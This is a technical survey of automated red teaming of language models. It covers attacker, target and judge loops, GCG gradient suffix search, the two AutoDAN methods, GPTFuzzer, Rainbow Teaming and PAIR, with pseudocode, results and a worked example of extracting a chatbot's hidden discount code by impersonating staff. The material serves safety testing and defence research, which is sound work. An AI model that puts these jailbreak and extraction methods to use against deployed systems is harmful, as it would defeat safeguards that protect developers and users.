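# Automated red teaming of language models with attacker, target and evaluator loops

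## The parts of the loop and the methods that came before it (2022 to mid-2023)

Automated red teaming tests a language model with attacks written by a program, usually another language model. Red teaming in general means attacking a system on purpose, so that the people responsible for it find its failures before anyone exploits them. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna et al., 2024) traces the practice to United States military simulations of the 1960s, which tried to anticipate Soviet threats. A red team plays the adversary, and a blue team fixes the weaknesses that the attacks expose. The paper distinguishes red teaming from benchmarking by comparing benchmarks to the existing tests that software engineers rerun after every change, and red teaming to looking for new bugs and writing tests for them.

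In automated red teaming, an attacker writes a prompt, a target (the model or application under test) answers it, and an evaluator, often called the judge, scores the answer. Each run has an objective, which is the forbidden behaviour the attacker tries to elicit. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework shared by a family of such systems, in which the attacker receives the evaluator's score, adapts the attack and tries again. This feedback makes the procedure a loop. The methods of 2022 and early 2023 had most of these parts, but none had a complete loop.

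### What an attacker is after, and what it can see

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with such a request anyway. In a prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in material that the model will read, such as a web page or an e-mail, to make it act against its user or developer. In an example from *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025), an injected instruction tricks a model into sending sensitive information to a malicious address. The person typing is the attacker in a jailbreak and often the victim in an injection. The methods in this section search for jailbreaks and other bad replies to direct questions, though the same search can be used to find injections.

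The attacker's access matters as much as its goal. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the target's outputs, as any customer would. With white-box access, it also sees the weights or the token probabilities (a token is a word or piece of a word, the unit of text that a language model reads and writes). The distinction is not always clear, because, as Verma and colleagues point out, some commercial interfaces have a setting for making particular tokens more or less likely that can reveal token probabilities to an outsider. They order attacks by the access each one needs, and the most people can use the attacks that need the least.

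People are good at red teaming, but automating it is useful because their time is expensive and they tend to repeat themselves. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, released 38,961 attacks from red teaming at Anthropic, and Purpura and colleagues cite that work for the observation that crowdsourced attacks can fall into templates without covering much new ground. Ganguli and colleagues also found that models trained with human feedback became harder to red team as they grew, which presumably means more paid hours for each failure found. Annotators also spend those hours reading toxic text. However, Lin and colleagues judge that automated searches, though systematic and scalable, often produce less varied attacks than people do.

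### The search problem

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, state the task in one line:

$$\text{find } P \text{ such that } \mathrm{JUDGE}(P,R)=1, \text{ where } R\sim q_T(P)$$

Here $P$ is a prompt, $T$ is the target, and $q_T(P)$ is the probability distribution over the target's possible responses to $P$. The notation $R \sim q_T(P)$ means that $R$ is one sample from that distribution. JUDGE is the evaluator, a function that returns 1 if the prompt and response together count as a jailbreak for the current objective and 0 otherwise.

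Because $R$ is a sample, the same prompt can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next, so a result depends on how many responses the tester draws. JUDGE is also fallible, so a prompt can satisfy the equation because JUDGE mistakenly marks a failed attack as successful.

The usual summary of an experiment is the attack success rate, the number of successes divided by the number of cases. A case may be an objective or a single attempt, and the two can give very different rates for the same run. If an attacker needs ten attempts to achieve each of ten objectives, its success rate is 100% by objective and 10% by attempt.

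A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size of Llama 2's, has about $10^{90}$ possible strings of only twenty tokens. No method can try every prompt, so each needs a way to choose what to try next. Lin and colleagues break such a method down into the space it searches (whole prompts, or only a suffix), its goal, and the operation that turns one candidate into the next. The two main forerunners of the loop are nearly opposite in all three respects.

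### A language model that writes the questions

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had one model write test questions, a second answer them, and a classifier flag the bad answers. The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model. The attacker was also Gopher, with a different prompt. For the evaluator, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Gopher on conversations in which paid people had tried to provoke chatbots. It estimated the probability that a reply was offensive.

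They compared four ways of producing the questions, each building on the output of an earlier one.

1. Zero-shot generation. The attacker continues a plain heading for a list of questions to ask someone. Half a million distinct questions made this way drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time, which gave 18,444 failures at almost no human effort.
2. Stochastic few-shot generation. Five of the zero-shot questions go into the attacker's prompt as examples, and questions that drew worse replies have a higher chance of selection. The new questions provoked more offensive replies and stayed about as varied.
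3. Supervised learning. Further training on the zero-shot questions that had worked makes the attacker more likely to write similar ones. It did roughly as well as the few-shot method, with less variety.
4. Reinforcement learning. The attacker writes questions, receives a reward that rises with the classifier's confidence that the reply was offensive, and has its weights adjusted to make high-reward questions more likely.

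Reinforcement learning of this kind tends to collapse onto a single high-scoring output. Perez and colleagues countered this with a penalty for moving away from the starting model's word probabilities. At the weakest penalty they tried, more than 40% of the target's replies were offensive, but 78% of the attacker's questions contained the word "invisible". Questions about what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it often drew offensive replies, so the 40% figure largely reflects one weakness counted many times. With the strongest penalty, the questions were about as difficult and as varied as those of the paid human adversaries.

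The generated questions covered topics that people had missed. Of the 100 noun phrases most strongly associated with offensive replies, 37 never appeared in the human data set. Of the questions people wrote, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of the zero-shot questions. Inoffensive questions that draw offensive replies are arguably more useful to find, since ordinary users will ask them.

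Changing the evaluator changed which failures the test could find. A program that searched the replies to the same half-million questions for runs of 13 consecutive words from the training data found 1,709 replies that repeated training text. Another test used questions about telephone numbers and a pattern matcher to find numbers in the replies. Of 100,000 replies, 3,206 contained a telephone number, and some of the numbers belonged to real people. Perez and colleagues warn that a flawed classifier will miss whole kinds of failure, and that one built to detect hate speech will not detect misinformation.

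Perez and colleagues also ran an experiment that came close to the later methods. The attacker held a conversation of up to 16 turns with the target, generating each message from the conversation so far. Offensive replies tended to become more common as the adversarial conversations went on, and each one made the next more likely. The attacker could use the target's replies, but it received no score for them, and nothing from a failed conversation carried over to the next.

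### Searching with gradients

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, July 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which leaves the request unchanged and searches for a string of tokens to append to it. GCG needs white-box access.

It starts from a substitute goal. Scoring a full harmful answer would require knowing in advance what that answer should say, and many different answers would do. GCG instead aims at the first words of the reply. It looks for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin with an agreement that restates the request, on the pattern "Sure, here is [the requested item]". The reasoning is that a model which has started this way will usually carry on. Restating the request matters, because a suffix that merely produced "Sure" might do so by changing the subject. If $x$ is the request with its suffix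 and $y^*$ is the chosen opening, GCG minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(y^* \mid x)$$

a quantity that falls as the opening becomes more probable. Text does not come in continuous amounts, so there is no sliding smoothly towards a better suffix. In the main experiments the search went as follows:

1. Begin with a suffix of 20 arbitrary tokens.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at each position. This gives a cheap estimate, for every token in the vocabulary, of how much putting it there would lower the loss. Keep the 256 most promising tokens for each position.
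3. From the resulting 5,120 single-token swaps, draw 512 at random.
4. Run the model on all 512 candidates to get their exact losses, and keep the best one.
5. Repeat from step 2, 500 times in all.

An earlier method, AutoPrompt, differed from GCG mainly in choosing one position in advance and trying replacements only there. GCG succeeded on 88% of strings at making Vicuna-7B, a small open model, output an exact harmful string, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt. On the more natural task of making a model attempt a forbidden instruction, GCG reached 99% on Vicuna-7B and 56% on Llama-2-7B-Chat when it optimised a separate suffix for each instruction.

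Zou and colleagues also optimised a single suffix for 25 behaviours, summing the losses and adding each new behaviour only once the suffix worked on the earlier ones. On 100 other behaviours, one such suffix succeeded 98% of the time against Vicuna-7B and 84% against Llama-2-7B-Chat. Suffixes optimised on open models also worked on commercial models whose weights the researchers had never seen, and this result attracted most of the attention. The best single suffix succeeded on 47.4% of 388 behaviours with GPT-3.5 and 34.5% with the March 2023 version of GPT-4. These rates rose to 86.6% and 46.9% when a behaviour counted as a success if any of several suffixes worked. Claude 2's rate was only 2.1% even by that count. All of these models are now obsolete, but almost every later paper shows a gap between the success rate of one suffix and the rate when any of several can succeed.

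With 512 candidates a step and 500 steps, GCG needs 256,000 evaluations of the model for one behaviour, and Chao and colleagues use that figure as its query count. The tester runs these evaluations on their own hardware, so they take computing time but do not trigger anyone's rate limit. A tester who sent that many prompts per objective to a commercial service could not expect to go unnoticed.

The resulting suffixes are also unreadable. The loss doesn't account for grammar or meaning, so the search selects whichever word fragments and punctuation make the opening most probable. A developer who receives such a string learns that the model can fail but very little about why. Purpura and colleagues note that these strings are commonly blocked by filters based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. Perez and colleagues had ruled out nonsense strings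 from the start because they wanted test cases that resembled what users might type.

Researchers still use GCG as a white-box baseline. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) adopts the standard formulation and varies where the block of tokens sits in the prompt.

Its evaluator was crude in places. Zou and colleagues counted a reasonable attempt at the forbidden task as a success and acknowledged that this might require human judgment. A follow-up, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), used a simpler rule taken from their work. An attack succeeds under this rule if the reply contains none of a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", so a reply of pure gibberish counts as a success.

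### What was missing

Neither earlier method had an attacker that read a refusal and wrote a better prompt for the same objective. Perez and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attacker used scores as a reward to update its weights over many questions. GCG kept working on one objective, but its feedback was a number measuring how likely the target was to begin its response with a sentence GCG's designers had chosen beforehand. It did not use the target's actual responses to choose the next token.

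An anecdote in the GCG paper suggests how much could be gained by rewording the readable part of the prompt. For the behaviours that suffixes optimised for 500 steps on other models had failed to elicit from GPT-3.5, one author reworded that part by hand, taking at most 30 seconds for each. Nearly all of them then worked. Only one person tried this, on one model, and the team did not repeat the exercise on the other commercial systems. But a language model can also reword prompts, and three months later Chao and colleagues published PAIR, which uses one to do so.

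### The general loop

With that step added, the procedure fits in a few lines:

```
given: objective O, attacker A, target T, evaluator J,
       query budget B, success threshold t

history = []
library = whatever earlier objectives left behind (may be empty)

repeat at most B times:
    P = A(O, history, library)     # write or revise a prompt
    R = T(P)                       # sample the target's response
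    S = J(O, P, R)                 # score it
    add (P, R, S) to history
    if S >= t: stop

update library from history
report the history and any successful P
```

A round is one pass through the repeated part of the loop. The query budget is the maximum number of prompts the attacker may send to the target for one objective.

Suppose a shop has a chatbot on its website. The developer's instructions contain a staff discount code and a rule against giving the code to customers. The objective is to make the chatbot reveal the code, and a simple evaluator returns 1 if the code appears in the reply and 0 otherwise.

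In the first round, the attacker has no history, so it asks outright for a discount code. The chatbot answers that it cannot share staff codes but offers to help with a code that is not working at the checkout. The score is 0, but the reply reveals that a staff code exists and that the chatbot will discuss codes with people who already have one. In the second round, the attacker uses that reply to pose as an employee whose code keeps failing, and asks whether the code contains a typing mistake. The chatbot supplies the correct spelling. The score is 1, the loop stops, and the developer learns to keep the code out of the chatbot's instructions. An attacker that had received only the 0 would have had no particular reason to try a typing mistake next.

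### Five choices that separate the later systems

Later systems nearly all fit the pseudocode. They differ in how they fill in five of its parts.

In the shop example, the attacker saw the target's reply and the score. It could also receive the evaluator's reasons, the full record of earlier attempts or, with white-box access, token probabilities and gradients. More information should improve its revisions, but testers cannot use a method that depends on gradients on a product they can reach only through a chat window.

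The search can be organized in several ways. A budget of sixty prompts can go into one sequence of sixty revisions or twenty separate sequences of three. The program can also build a tree, in which promising prompts get several successors and poor ones get none, or keep a population of prompts and recombine them. A long sequence suits objectives that need many refinements, but it wastes the budget if the first idea is bad.

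Evaluators differ in the signal they return. A score of 0 or 1 doesn't show whether a failed attempt came close. A grade from 1 to 10 can, if it reflects how close the attempt came, and the attacker can then build on its better attempts. The shop's evaluator was unlikely to make mistakes because it only had to check for a fixed string, the code. Most objectives have no such string, so the evaluator makes more mistakes, which misdirect the search and distort the final count.

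Systems differ in what they keep between objectives. The simplest loops keep nothing. GCG's universal suffix was already a primitive kind of memory, as were the trained weights of the attacker that generated the question about invisibility. Some later systems keep a written library of strategies for the attacker to use, and others continue training the attacker.

Stopping the loop at the first success takes fewer attempts but yields only one failure per objective. Continuing takes more attempts and may show whether the target has one weakness or many. The attempt budget matters when interpreting any published success rate, because the share of objectives with a recorded success can rise but not fall as more attempts are allowed, and each further attempt gives the evaluator another chance to record a false success.

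## AutoDAN and the evolution of prompt populations (2023 to 2024)

A genetic algorithm scores a population of candidate solutions, keeps the best, and makes new candidates by recombining and slightly altering the others. *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, October 2023) applied this method to jailbreak prompts. DAN stands for "Do Anything Now", a series of prompts that chatbot users had been writing by hand since 2022, in which the model plays a character with no restrictions. These prompts are readable, unlike GCG's suffixes, but writing them is slow and a model update can make them useless. AutoDAN was meant to produce readable prompts automatically.

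### How AutoDAN breeds prompts

The fitness $S$ of a prompt is GCG's loss with the sign reversed, that is, the log-probability that the target begins its reply with the chosen affirmative opening. It is never above zero, and values nearer zero are better. The plain version of the method, AutoDAN-GA, uses it as follows:

1. Take one hand-written jailbreak prompt, the prototype, and have GPT-4 reword it repeatedly. The rewordings form the first population.
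2. Compute the fitness of every prompt.
3. Copy the fittest 10% unchanged into the next generation. Because of these elite survivors, the best score can never get worse.
4. Draw parents for the remaining places at random, with fitter prompts more likely to be drawn.
5. With a probability of 0.5, cross a pair of parents. The program cuts both prompts at up to five sentence boundaries and tosses a coin for each stretch of text to decide which of two children receives it.
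6. With a probability of 0.01, have GPT-4 reword a child. This is the mutation.
7. Stop when the target's reply contains no phrase from a list of refusals, or after 100 iterations.

Step 4 uses the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities:

$$P_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

Suppose three prompts have losses of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, and so fitnesses of −1.0, −1.5 and −2.0. The exponentials of the fitnesses are 0.368, 0.223 and 0.135, which add up to 0.726. Dividing each by the total gives selection probabilities of about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The worst prompt still gets almost a fifth of the draws, which keeps its sentences available for later combinations. The probabilities depend only on the differences between losses, so when these are tiny, selection barely favors the better prompts. For example, losses of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 give each prompt a probability of about a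 third.

In Liu and colleagues' plot of the search, the plain version's loss soon levels off. Crossover moves whole sentences around without changing the words in them, and a mutation rate of 1% introduces hardly any new sentences. The algorithm therefore stops improving once it has found the best arrangement of the sentences it has.

The hierarchical version, AutoDAN-HGA, adds a search over words. It scores each word, except very common words and proper nouns, by the average fitness of the prompts that contain it. It then averages that result with the word's stored score from earlier iterations. If the stored score is −1.6 and the current generation's average is −1.2, the new score is −1.4. This method is called momentum word scoring, and the averaging with earlier scores limits how much one unusual generation can change the ranking. The top-scoring words can then replace their near-synonyms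 in other prompts. AutoDAN-HGA runs five of these word-level iterations for each round of sentence crossover, and its loss kept falling after the plain version's loss had stopped. The scores are rough, since a word can rank highly just because it occurs in good prompts.

### A formula and a word list as the evaluator

AutoDAN's search uses a fitness formula to compare prompts and a list of 28 phrases to decide when to stop, without a second model to judge the replies. The formula needs the target's token probabilities, so AutoDAN is a white-box method in practice, although it doesn't use gradients. These probabilities give a finely graded score, so two prompts that both end in refusal can have quite different fitnesses, and the search can build on the better one.

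However, the formula covers only the first few words of the reply. A prompt can score well even if the target agrees and then drifts off the subject, while a full harmful answer that opens differently would earn a poor score. As with GCG, the text of a refusal does not influence the next prompt.

Like the earlier refusal-phrase rule, the word list tends to count nonsense as a success. It also counts a complete answer as a refusal if a warning with a listed word such as "illegal" or "unethical" follows it. Liu and colleagues checked the list on 50 replies that GCG had drawn from Llama 2, with five people voting on whether each reply really answered the request. The vote and the list both gave seven successes (14%), but they disagreed on twelve of the 50 replies (24%). They therefore had only one success in common, and the voters rejected the other six replies that the list had counted as successes.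 GPT-4's verdicts matched the human vote on 90% of the replies, and Liu and colleagues report its count alongside the keyword count.

### Results on the models of 2023

The main test used the 520 requests in AdvBench, a collection by Zou and colleagues. AutoDAN evolved a separate prompt for each request, so the percentages below are shares of requests. Llama 2 ran without a system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the conversation.

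| Method | Vicuna-7B, keyword count | Vicuna-7B, GPT-4 count | Llama-2-7B-Chat, keyword count | Llama-2-7B-Chat, GPT-4 count | Perplexity of the Llama 2 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written DAN prompt | 34.2% | 33.9% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 23 |
| GCG | 97.1% | 87.5% | 45.4% | 43.1% | 1,028 |
| AutoDAN-GA | 97.3% | 95.0% | 56.2% | 58.5% | 40 |
| AutoDAN-HGA | 97.7% | 91.7% | 60.8% | 65.6% | 54 |

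The hierarchical search clearly helped on Llama 2, the hardest target. When GPT-4 judged whether attacks succeeded, the hierarchical version did slightly worse than the plain one on Vicuna and on Guanaco-7B, a third open model. GCG beat both versions on Guanaco-7B. Swapping words also made the prompts a little less fluent, though they remained far closer to normal text than GCG's.

That fluency mattered when the target model had a defence. With a filter that rejected any input above a perplexity threshold, GCG's keyword success rate fell from 97.1% to 39.2% on Vicuna and from 45.4% to zero on Llama 2. AutoDAN-HGA's rates didn't change. In a smaller test with 100 requests, GPT-3.5 paraphrased each prompt before Vicuna saw it. GCG dropped from 97% to 6%, because the paraphrase usually left out the garbled suffix. AutoDAN-HGA dropped from 97% to 68%.

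AutoDAN's prompts also transferred between models better than GCG's. Prompts evolved on Llama 2 worked on Vicuna for 72.9% of requests, compared with 13.7% for GCG, and on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 for 65.8%, compared with 16.5% for GCG. Transfer to stronger targets was poor. Prompts evolved on Vicuna worked on Llama 2 only 6.4% of the time, and those evolved on Llama 2 worked on the June 2023 version of GPT-4 about 1% of the time. Liu and colleagues also tried each prompt on the next 20 requests in the list. On Llama 2, the hierarchical version's prompts succeeded in 28.1% of these cases and GCG's in 12.9%.

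AutoDAN's success came mostly from its starting prompts. Against Llama 2, a basic genetic algorithm succeeded on 41.5% of requests when it started from the DAN prototype, compared with 27.3% when it started from a generic instruction of similar length. Using GPT-4 for the rewording raised the rate to 56.2%, and the word-level search added the last 4.6 points. GPT-4 presumably helped most by rewording the first population, since mutation affects only 1% of children. A separate comparison on 100 requests supports this, with a success rate of 51% when the language model reworded the first population and 33% when dictionary synonyms were used instead. *HarmBench* (2024), a standard test suite for comparing attacks, calls AutoDAN "semi-automated" because it depends on hand-written prompts.

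Each request took an average of 715 seconds on one A100 graphics processor, compared with 922 for GCG. The improvements that raised the success rate also saved time, because the search stops once it succeeds. Liu and colleagues still list the computation required as a limitation.

The AutoDAN paper also acknowledges that the algorithm does poorly on Llama 2 with a robust system prompt, and compares the problem to vanishing gradients, where a learning signal becomes too weak to follow. One possible explanation is that every prompt in the population is then about equally bad, so softmax selection barely distinguishes between parents. So the 60.8% in the table is for Llama 2 without such a system prompt, which any developer could add in a few lines of text.

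### Another method with the same name

In the same month, *AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a different method with the same name. Like GCG, it uses gradients to choose a suffix for the request, aiming to make the target model begin its reply affirmatively. But it writes the suffix from left to right, one token at a time, as a language model writes text.

The program scores each candidate for the next token by a weighted sum of two quantities. The first is a gradient-based estimate of how far the token would push the target towards agreeing, and the second is the token's log-probability given the words before it. The program shortlists the highest-scoring tokens, computes the first quantity exactly for those, and samples one. When many words would fit, their probabilities are similar, so the choice depends on the push towards agreement, but when grammar allows only one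 continuation, the program picks that one. The resulting suffixes are readable even though the method starts without a hand-written prompt, and Zhu and colleagues found that some used strategies familiar from manual jailbreaks. With another objective, the same procedure made models reveal their system prompts.

The AutoDAN that *HarmBench* compares with other attacks is the genetic algorithm. *AutoDAN-Turbo* (2024), from a group that overlaps with Liu's, is a third design, which stores and reuses attack strategies.

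### GPTFuzzer: evolution without token probabilities

A tester who sees only a chatbot's replies can't compute AutoDAN's fitness score. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, September 2023) had already introduced a population method that needs only the replies. It borrows from fuzzing, in which software testers feed a program many altered inputs and keep those that trigger new behaviour as starting points for further alterations.

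GPTFuzzer evolves templates, which are jailbreak prompts with a blank where any forbidden question can go. It began with 77 templates that people had posted online. In each iteration, the program picks a template, has ChatGPT alter it, inserts a question, sends the result to the target and classifies the reply. It adds the altered template to the pool if the attack succeeds and discards it otherwise. ChatGPT can write a new template in the same style, combine two templates, add text at the beginning of one, shorten it or rephrase it.

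With a growing pool, choosing which template to alter becomes a problem in its own right. A standard answer is the upper confidence bound (UCB), which gives each template the score

$$\text{score} = \bar r + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n+1}}$$

where $\bar r$ is its average reward so far, $n$ is the number of times the program has chosen it, $N$ is the total number of iterations and $c$ is a constant. The first term favours templates that have worked and the second favours those that have had few chances. After 100 iterations with $c = 0.5$, a template with an average reward of 0.5 over nine choices scores about 0.98. One that the program has never chosen scores about 1.52, so it goes next.

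Yu and colleagues found that UCB could still keep selecting the descendants of one early success. Their rule, MCTS-Explore, arranges the pool as a family tree, with the human templates at the top and each mutant below its parent. The program starts at the top and moves to the child with the highest UCB score at each level. It sometimes stops partway, so older templates stay in use, and it gives less reward for successes far down a branch, which makes it less likely to keep extending long lineages. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the best template found with this rule worked on 60% of 100 questions, compared with 55% for UCB, 37% for random choice and 29% for taking the templates in turn.

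The human templates were already strong against weaker models. The best one worked on 99 of the 100 questions with both ChatGPT and Vicuna-7B. With Llama-2-7B-Chat, the best one worked on only 20, and none of the 77 templates worked on 46 of the questions. Yu and colleagues ran GPTFuzzer on each of these 46 with a budget of 500 queries. Starting from the five best human templates, it succeeded on all 46, with an average of about 22 queries. Starting from the 47 templates that had not worked on Llama-2-7B-Chat for any question, it succeeded on 21, with an average of 359 queries. A model trained to refuse known templates may therefore still be vulnerable to slight variations of them.

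The search for general templates took many more queries. Each new template was tested on all 100 questions, so a budget of 50,000 queries covered 500 templates. As with GCG's suffixes, the success rate was higher when several templates were tried and only one had to work. Using the five best templates raised the rate on Llama 2 from 60% to 87%.

In a transfer test, GPTFuzzer used 80,000 queries to evolve templates on ChatGPT, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat together. Yu and colleagues then tried the best five templates on 100 new questions. At least one template worked for more than 90% of the questions on Claude 2 and more than 60% on GPT-4, using the 2023 versions of both models. Nearly all of AutoDAN's transferred prompts had failed on GPT-4, but the two results aren't directly comparable because AutoDAN used one prompt per request, evolved its prompts on a single model, and used a different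 evaluator.

GPTFuzzer's evaluator was RoBERTa, a small language model that Yu and colleagues trained on ChatGPT replies they had labelled by hand. It matched their labels on 96% of held-out replies, compared with 71% for a rule based on refusal phrases. *HarmBench* later tested it on harmful text unrelated to the behaviour in question, and it was right only 35% of the time. The classifier's input includes the reply but not the question, so it cannot detect when a reply answers something else. GPTFuzzer used the same classifier to choose which templates to keep and to count successes, so a template that exploited its errors would have been more likely to survive and would have inflated the reported success count.

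Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the evolved templates often resemble the human-written ones they came from, and that the questions stay unchanged, so a keyword filter could catch them. Neither GPTFuzzer nor the genetic AutoDAN did well against later defences. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) compared attacks on 240 *HarmBench* behaviours. Against three models with newer defences, AutoDAN succeeded on 0.4%, 0% and 29.6% of the behaviours and GPTFuzzer on 0.8%, 0% and 34.2%. People who attacked the same models over several conversation turns succeeded on 52% to 88% of the behaviours, so the automated attacks' low scores were poor evidence that the models were safe.

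### Rainbow Teaming: one survivor for each kind of attack

Selection by fitness alone tends to fill a population with relatives of its best member, much as Perez and colleagues' trained attacker kept returning to invisibility. This does no harm if the tester needs only one working prompt. Quality-diversity search is a branch of evolutionary computing that looks for many good solutions of different kinds. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, brought it to red teaming in February 2024, building on an algorithm called MAP-Elites. If $d(x)$ is the kind of solution that $x$ belongs to and $f(x)$ is its quality, the search looks for

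$$x_z^* = \arg\max_{x\,:\,d(x)=z} f(x) \quad \text{for every kind } z$$

In the safety experiments, a kind was a combination of one of ten risk categories, such as fraud or self-harm, and one of ten attack styles, such as role play or misspelling. That makes a grid of 100 cells, the archive, and each cell holds one prompt. An iteration goes as follows:

1. Pick any prompt in the archive as the parent, and pick a different cell to fill, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak.
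2. Have a language model (Llama 2 70B) rewrite the parent twice, first to fit the new cell's risk and then to fit its style.
3. Discard the result if it is too similar to its parent. This removed about 24% of candidates.
4. Send the new prompt to the target.
5. Have a judge, also Llama 2 70B, compare the reply with the one that the cell's current prompt drew, and keep the prompt behind the more harmful reply.

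A new prompt can replace only the prompt already in its own cell, so a strong role-play prompt about fraud cannot replace a mediocre misspelled one about self-harm, though it can be the parent of a prompt that does. Samvelyan and colleagues call such parents stepping stones. The full method did better than both a version that wrote every prompt from scratch and one that improved each cell in isolation.

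The judge compares two replies instead of grading each one. Samvelyan and colleagues tested this choice by replacing the judge with a score, the probability that a reply was unsafe according to the safety classifier Llama Guard. The search soon pushed this score to its maximum of 1.0, after which hardly any new prompt could replace an old one. The resulting archive did better than the comparison-based one when evaluated by Llama Guard but worse when evaluated by GPT-4, which suggests that the search had overfitted to Llama Guard. Comparisons have no maximum score, so the archive built with them kept changing even after it was full of successful prompts.

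After 2,000 iterations, GPT-4 judged that about 92% of the prompts in the archive drew unsafe replies from Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% from Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Removing the similarity filter raised the rate on Llama 2 to 99% but made the prompts less varied, which the success rate alone would not show. Their overlap in wording, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.42 to 0.79.

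These percentages are shares of cells, so they don't mean that the method can achieve 92% of objectives chosen in advance. The rewriting model could pick any fraud-related request that the target would answer. Samvelyan and colleagues also tested the method on the 100 specific behaviours of the JailbreakBench test set. With 1,000 prompts and four replies to each, it succeeded on seven behaviours according to that benchmark's classifier and 41 according to Llama Guard. PAIR, using the same model to write its prompts, succeeded on one and 11 respectively with 2,000 prompts. *AutoDAN-Turbo* ran Rainbow Teaming on *HarmBench*'s predefined behaviours and reports a success rate of 19.8% for Llama 2-chat 7B and an average of 33.1% over all its targets.

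As with AutoDAN, a system prompt made a large difference. One that stressed safety cut the attack success rate on Llama 2-chat 7B from 92% to 51% when GPT-4 judged the responses, and from 95% to 74% when Llama Guard did. Meta had withdrawn that system prompt because it made the model refuse too many harmless questions.

The variety helped when the prompts were used as training data. Samvelyan and colleagues made 15 archives of prompts against Llama 2-chat 7B and trained the model to refuse the prompts in 12 of them. On the 300 prompts in the other three, the success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%, with little change in the model's scores on mathematics and general knowledge. They then ran the whole search again on the retrained model, and the success rate reached 39%. This figure is more informative because the new search could look for weaknesses that remained after training, while the held-out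 prompts came from a search against the old model.

Testers can use the method to look for other failures by changing the grid and the judge. In a version for cybersecurity, the grid combined ten cyberattack tactics with ten prompt lengths. An automatic evaluator classed every prompt in the final archives as a success for all four target models, whereas human experts put the success rate between 80% and 94%.

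A run takes about two days on a large cluster and sends the target tens of thousands of prompts. Someone also has to choose the categories beforehand, and a weakness that fits none of them may go unnoticed. Because each cell holds one prompt, the archive can never hold more prompts than the grid has cells. *RainbowPlus* (2025) removes this limit by keeping every prompt that qualifies for a cell, and it generates 20 candidates per iteration.

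## PAIR: an attacker that revises its prompt after each refusal (October 2023)

In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), the attacker model receives each refusal before it writes the next prompt. The population methods use the target's reply only to decide which prompts to keep, and the model that rewrites the prompts never receives it. Chao and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania took the idea for PAIR from social engineering, in which a con artist adjusts the story to the victim's reactions. The method needs only black-box access to the target and the attacker.

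### What the attacker reads and writes

The attacker is an ordinary chat model with no training in red teaming, so its system prompt has to explain the whole task. The prompt states the objective and describes what refusals and successes look like. It also includes an instruction to make the target's reply begin with an affirmative sentence, the kind of opening that GCG optimises for, and a few examples of prompts that have worked, each with an explanation.

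The first version of PAIR gave the attacker a single set of instructions, which recommended role play, deception and emotional manipulation. For a revised version in July 2024, Chao and colleagues used a template with a slot for the strategy and filled it in three ways. One tells the attacker to place the request in a fictional scene, another to argue that answering is reasonable, and the third to cite a respected authority. Each stream of attempts keeps the same strategy throughout, so using all three gives the search some variety from the start.

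*All in How You Ask for It* (2024), which proposes a simpler black-box attack, notes that PAIR runs without human intervention and then calls its instructions highly sophisticated and complex. Both descriptions are accurate. PAIR generates the individual attacks automatically, but people had to put a good deal of work into writing the instructions and choosing the examples, much as AutoDAN's users had to supply a hand-written prototype.

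In each round the attacker first writes a few sentences, called the improvement, on why the last prompt failed and what to change. It then writes a new prompt, which is the only text the target receives. In the shop example from earlier, the attacker would use the improvement to explain why it should pose as an employee whose code keeps failing.

The improvement is a form of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. It also lets the tester read the attacker's explanations as the attack proceeds, which Chao and colleagues present as an aid to interpretation. These explanations are useful leads, but the attacker's stated reason for a change may not be why the change worked.

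Models do not always follow the required format, so with open models the program writes the first few characters of the attacker's output, up to the point where the improvement begins. It stops the output as soon as the attacker closes the structure, because the model sometimes adds stray remarks after that. The program cannot write the start of the output for a commercial attacker accessed through an API. Without that opening text, GPT-3.5, for example, tended to invent an improvement in the first round, when there was no earlier prompt to improve.

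### One stream of attempts

Chao and colleagues call one sequence of revisions a stream. With $A$ for the attacker, $T$ for the target and $C$ for the attacker's conversation history, a stream of depth $K$ runs as follows:

```
put objective O into the system prompt of A
C = []

repeat K times:
    improvement, P = A(C)      # assess the last attempt, write a new prompt
    R = T(P)                   # the target sees P and nothing else
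    S = JUDGE(P, R)
    if S = jailbroken: return P
    add P, R and S to C

return failure
```

The history $C$ is a chat between the attacker and the program. The attacker's turns are its earlier outputs, and the program replies to each with the target's response, a reminder of the objective and the score. The history grows every round, so in long streams the program drops the oldest turns to keep it within the attacker's context window, the amount of text a model can process at once.

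Unlike the attacker, the target has no record of earlier attempts, because it receives each prompt as the first message of a new conversation. This helps the attacker, since earlier attempts cannot make the target more likely to refuse. A successful prompt also works on its own, so a tester can rerun it, send it to another model or add it to a training set without reconstructing the conversation that led to it. However, PAIR cannot find failures that take several turns to develop, like those in Perez and colleagues' conversations. Chao and colleagues left multi-turn conversations for future work.

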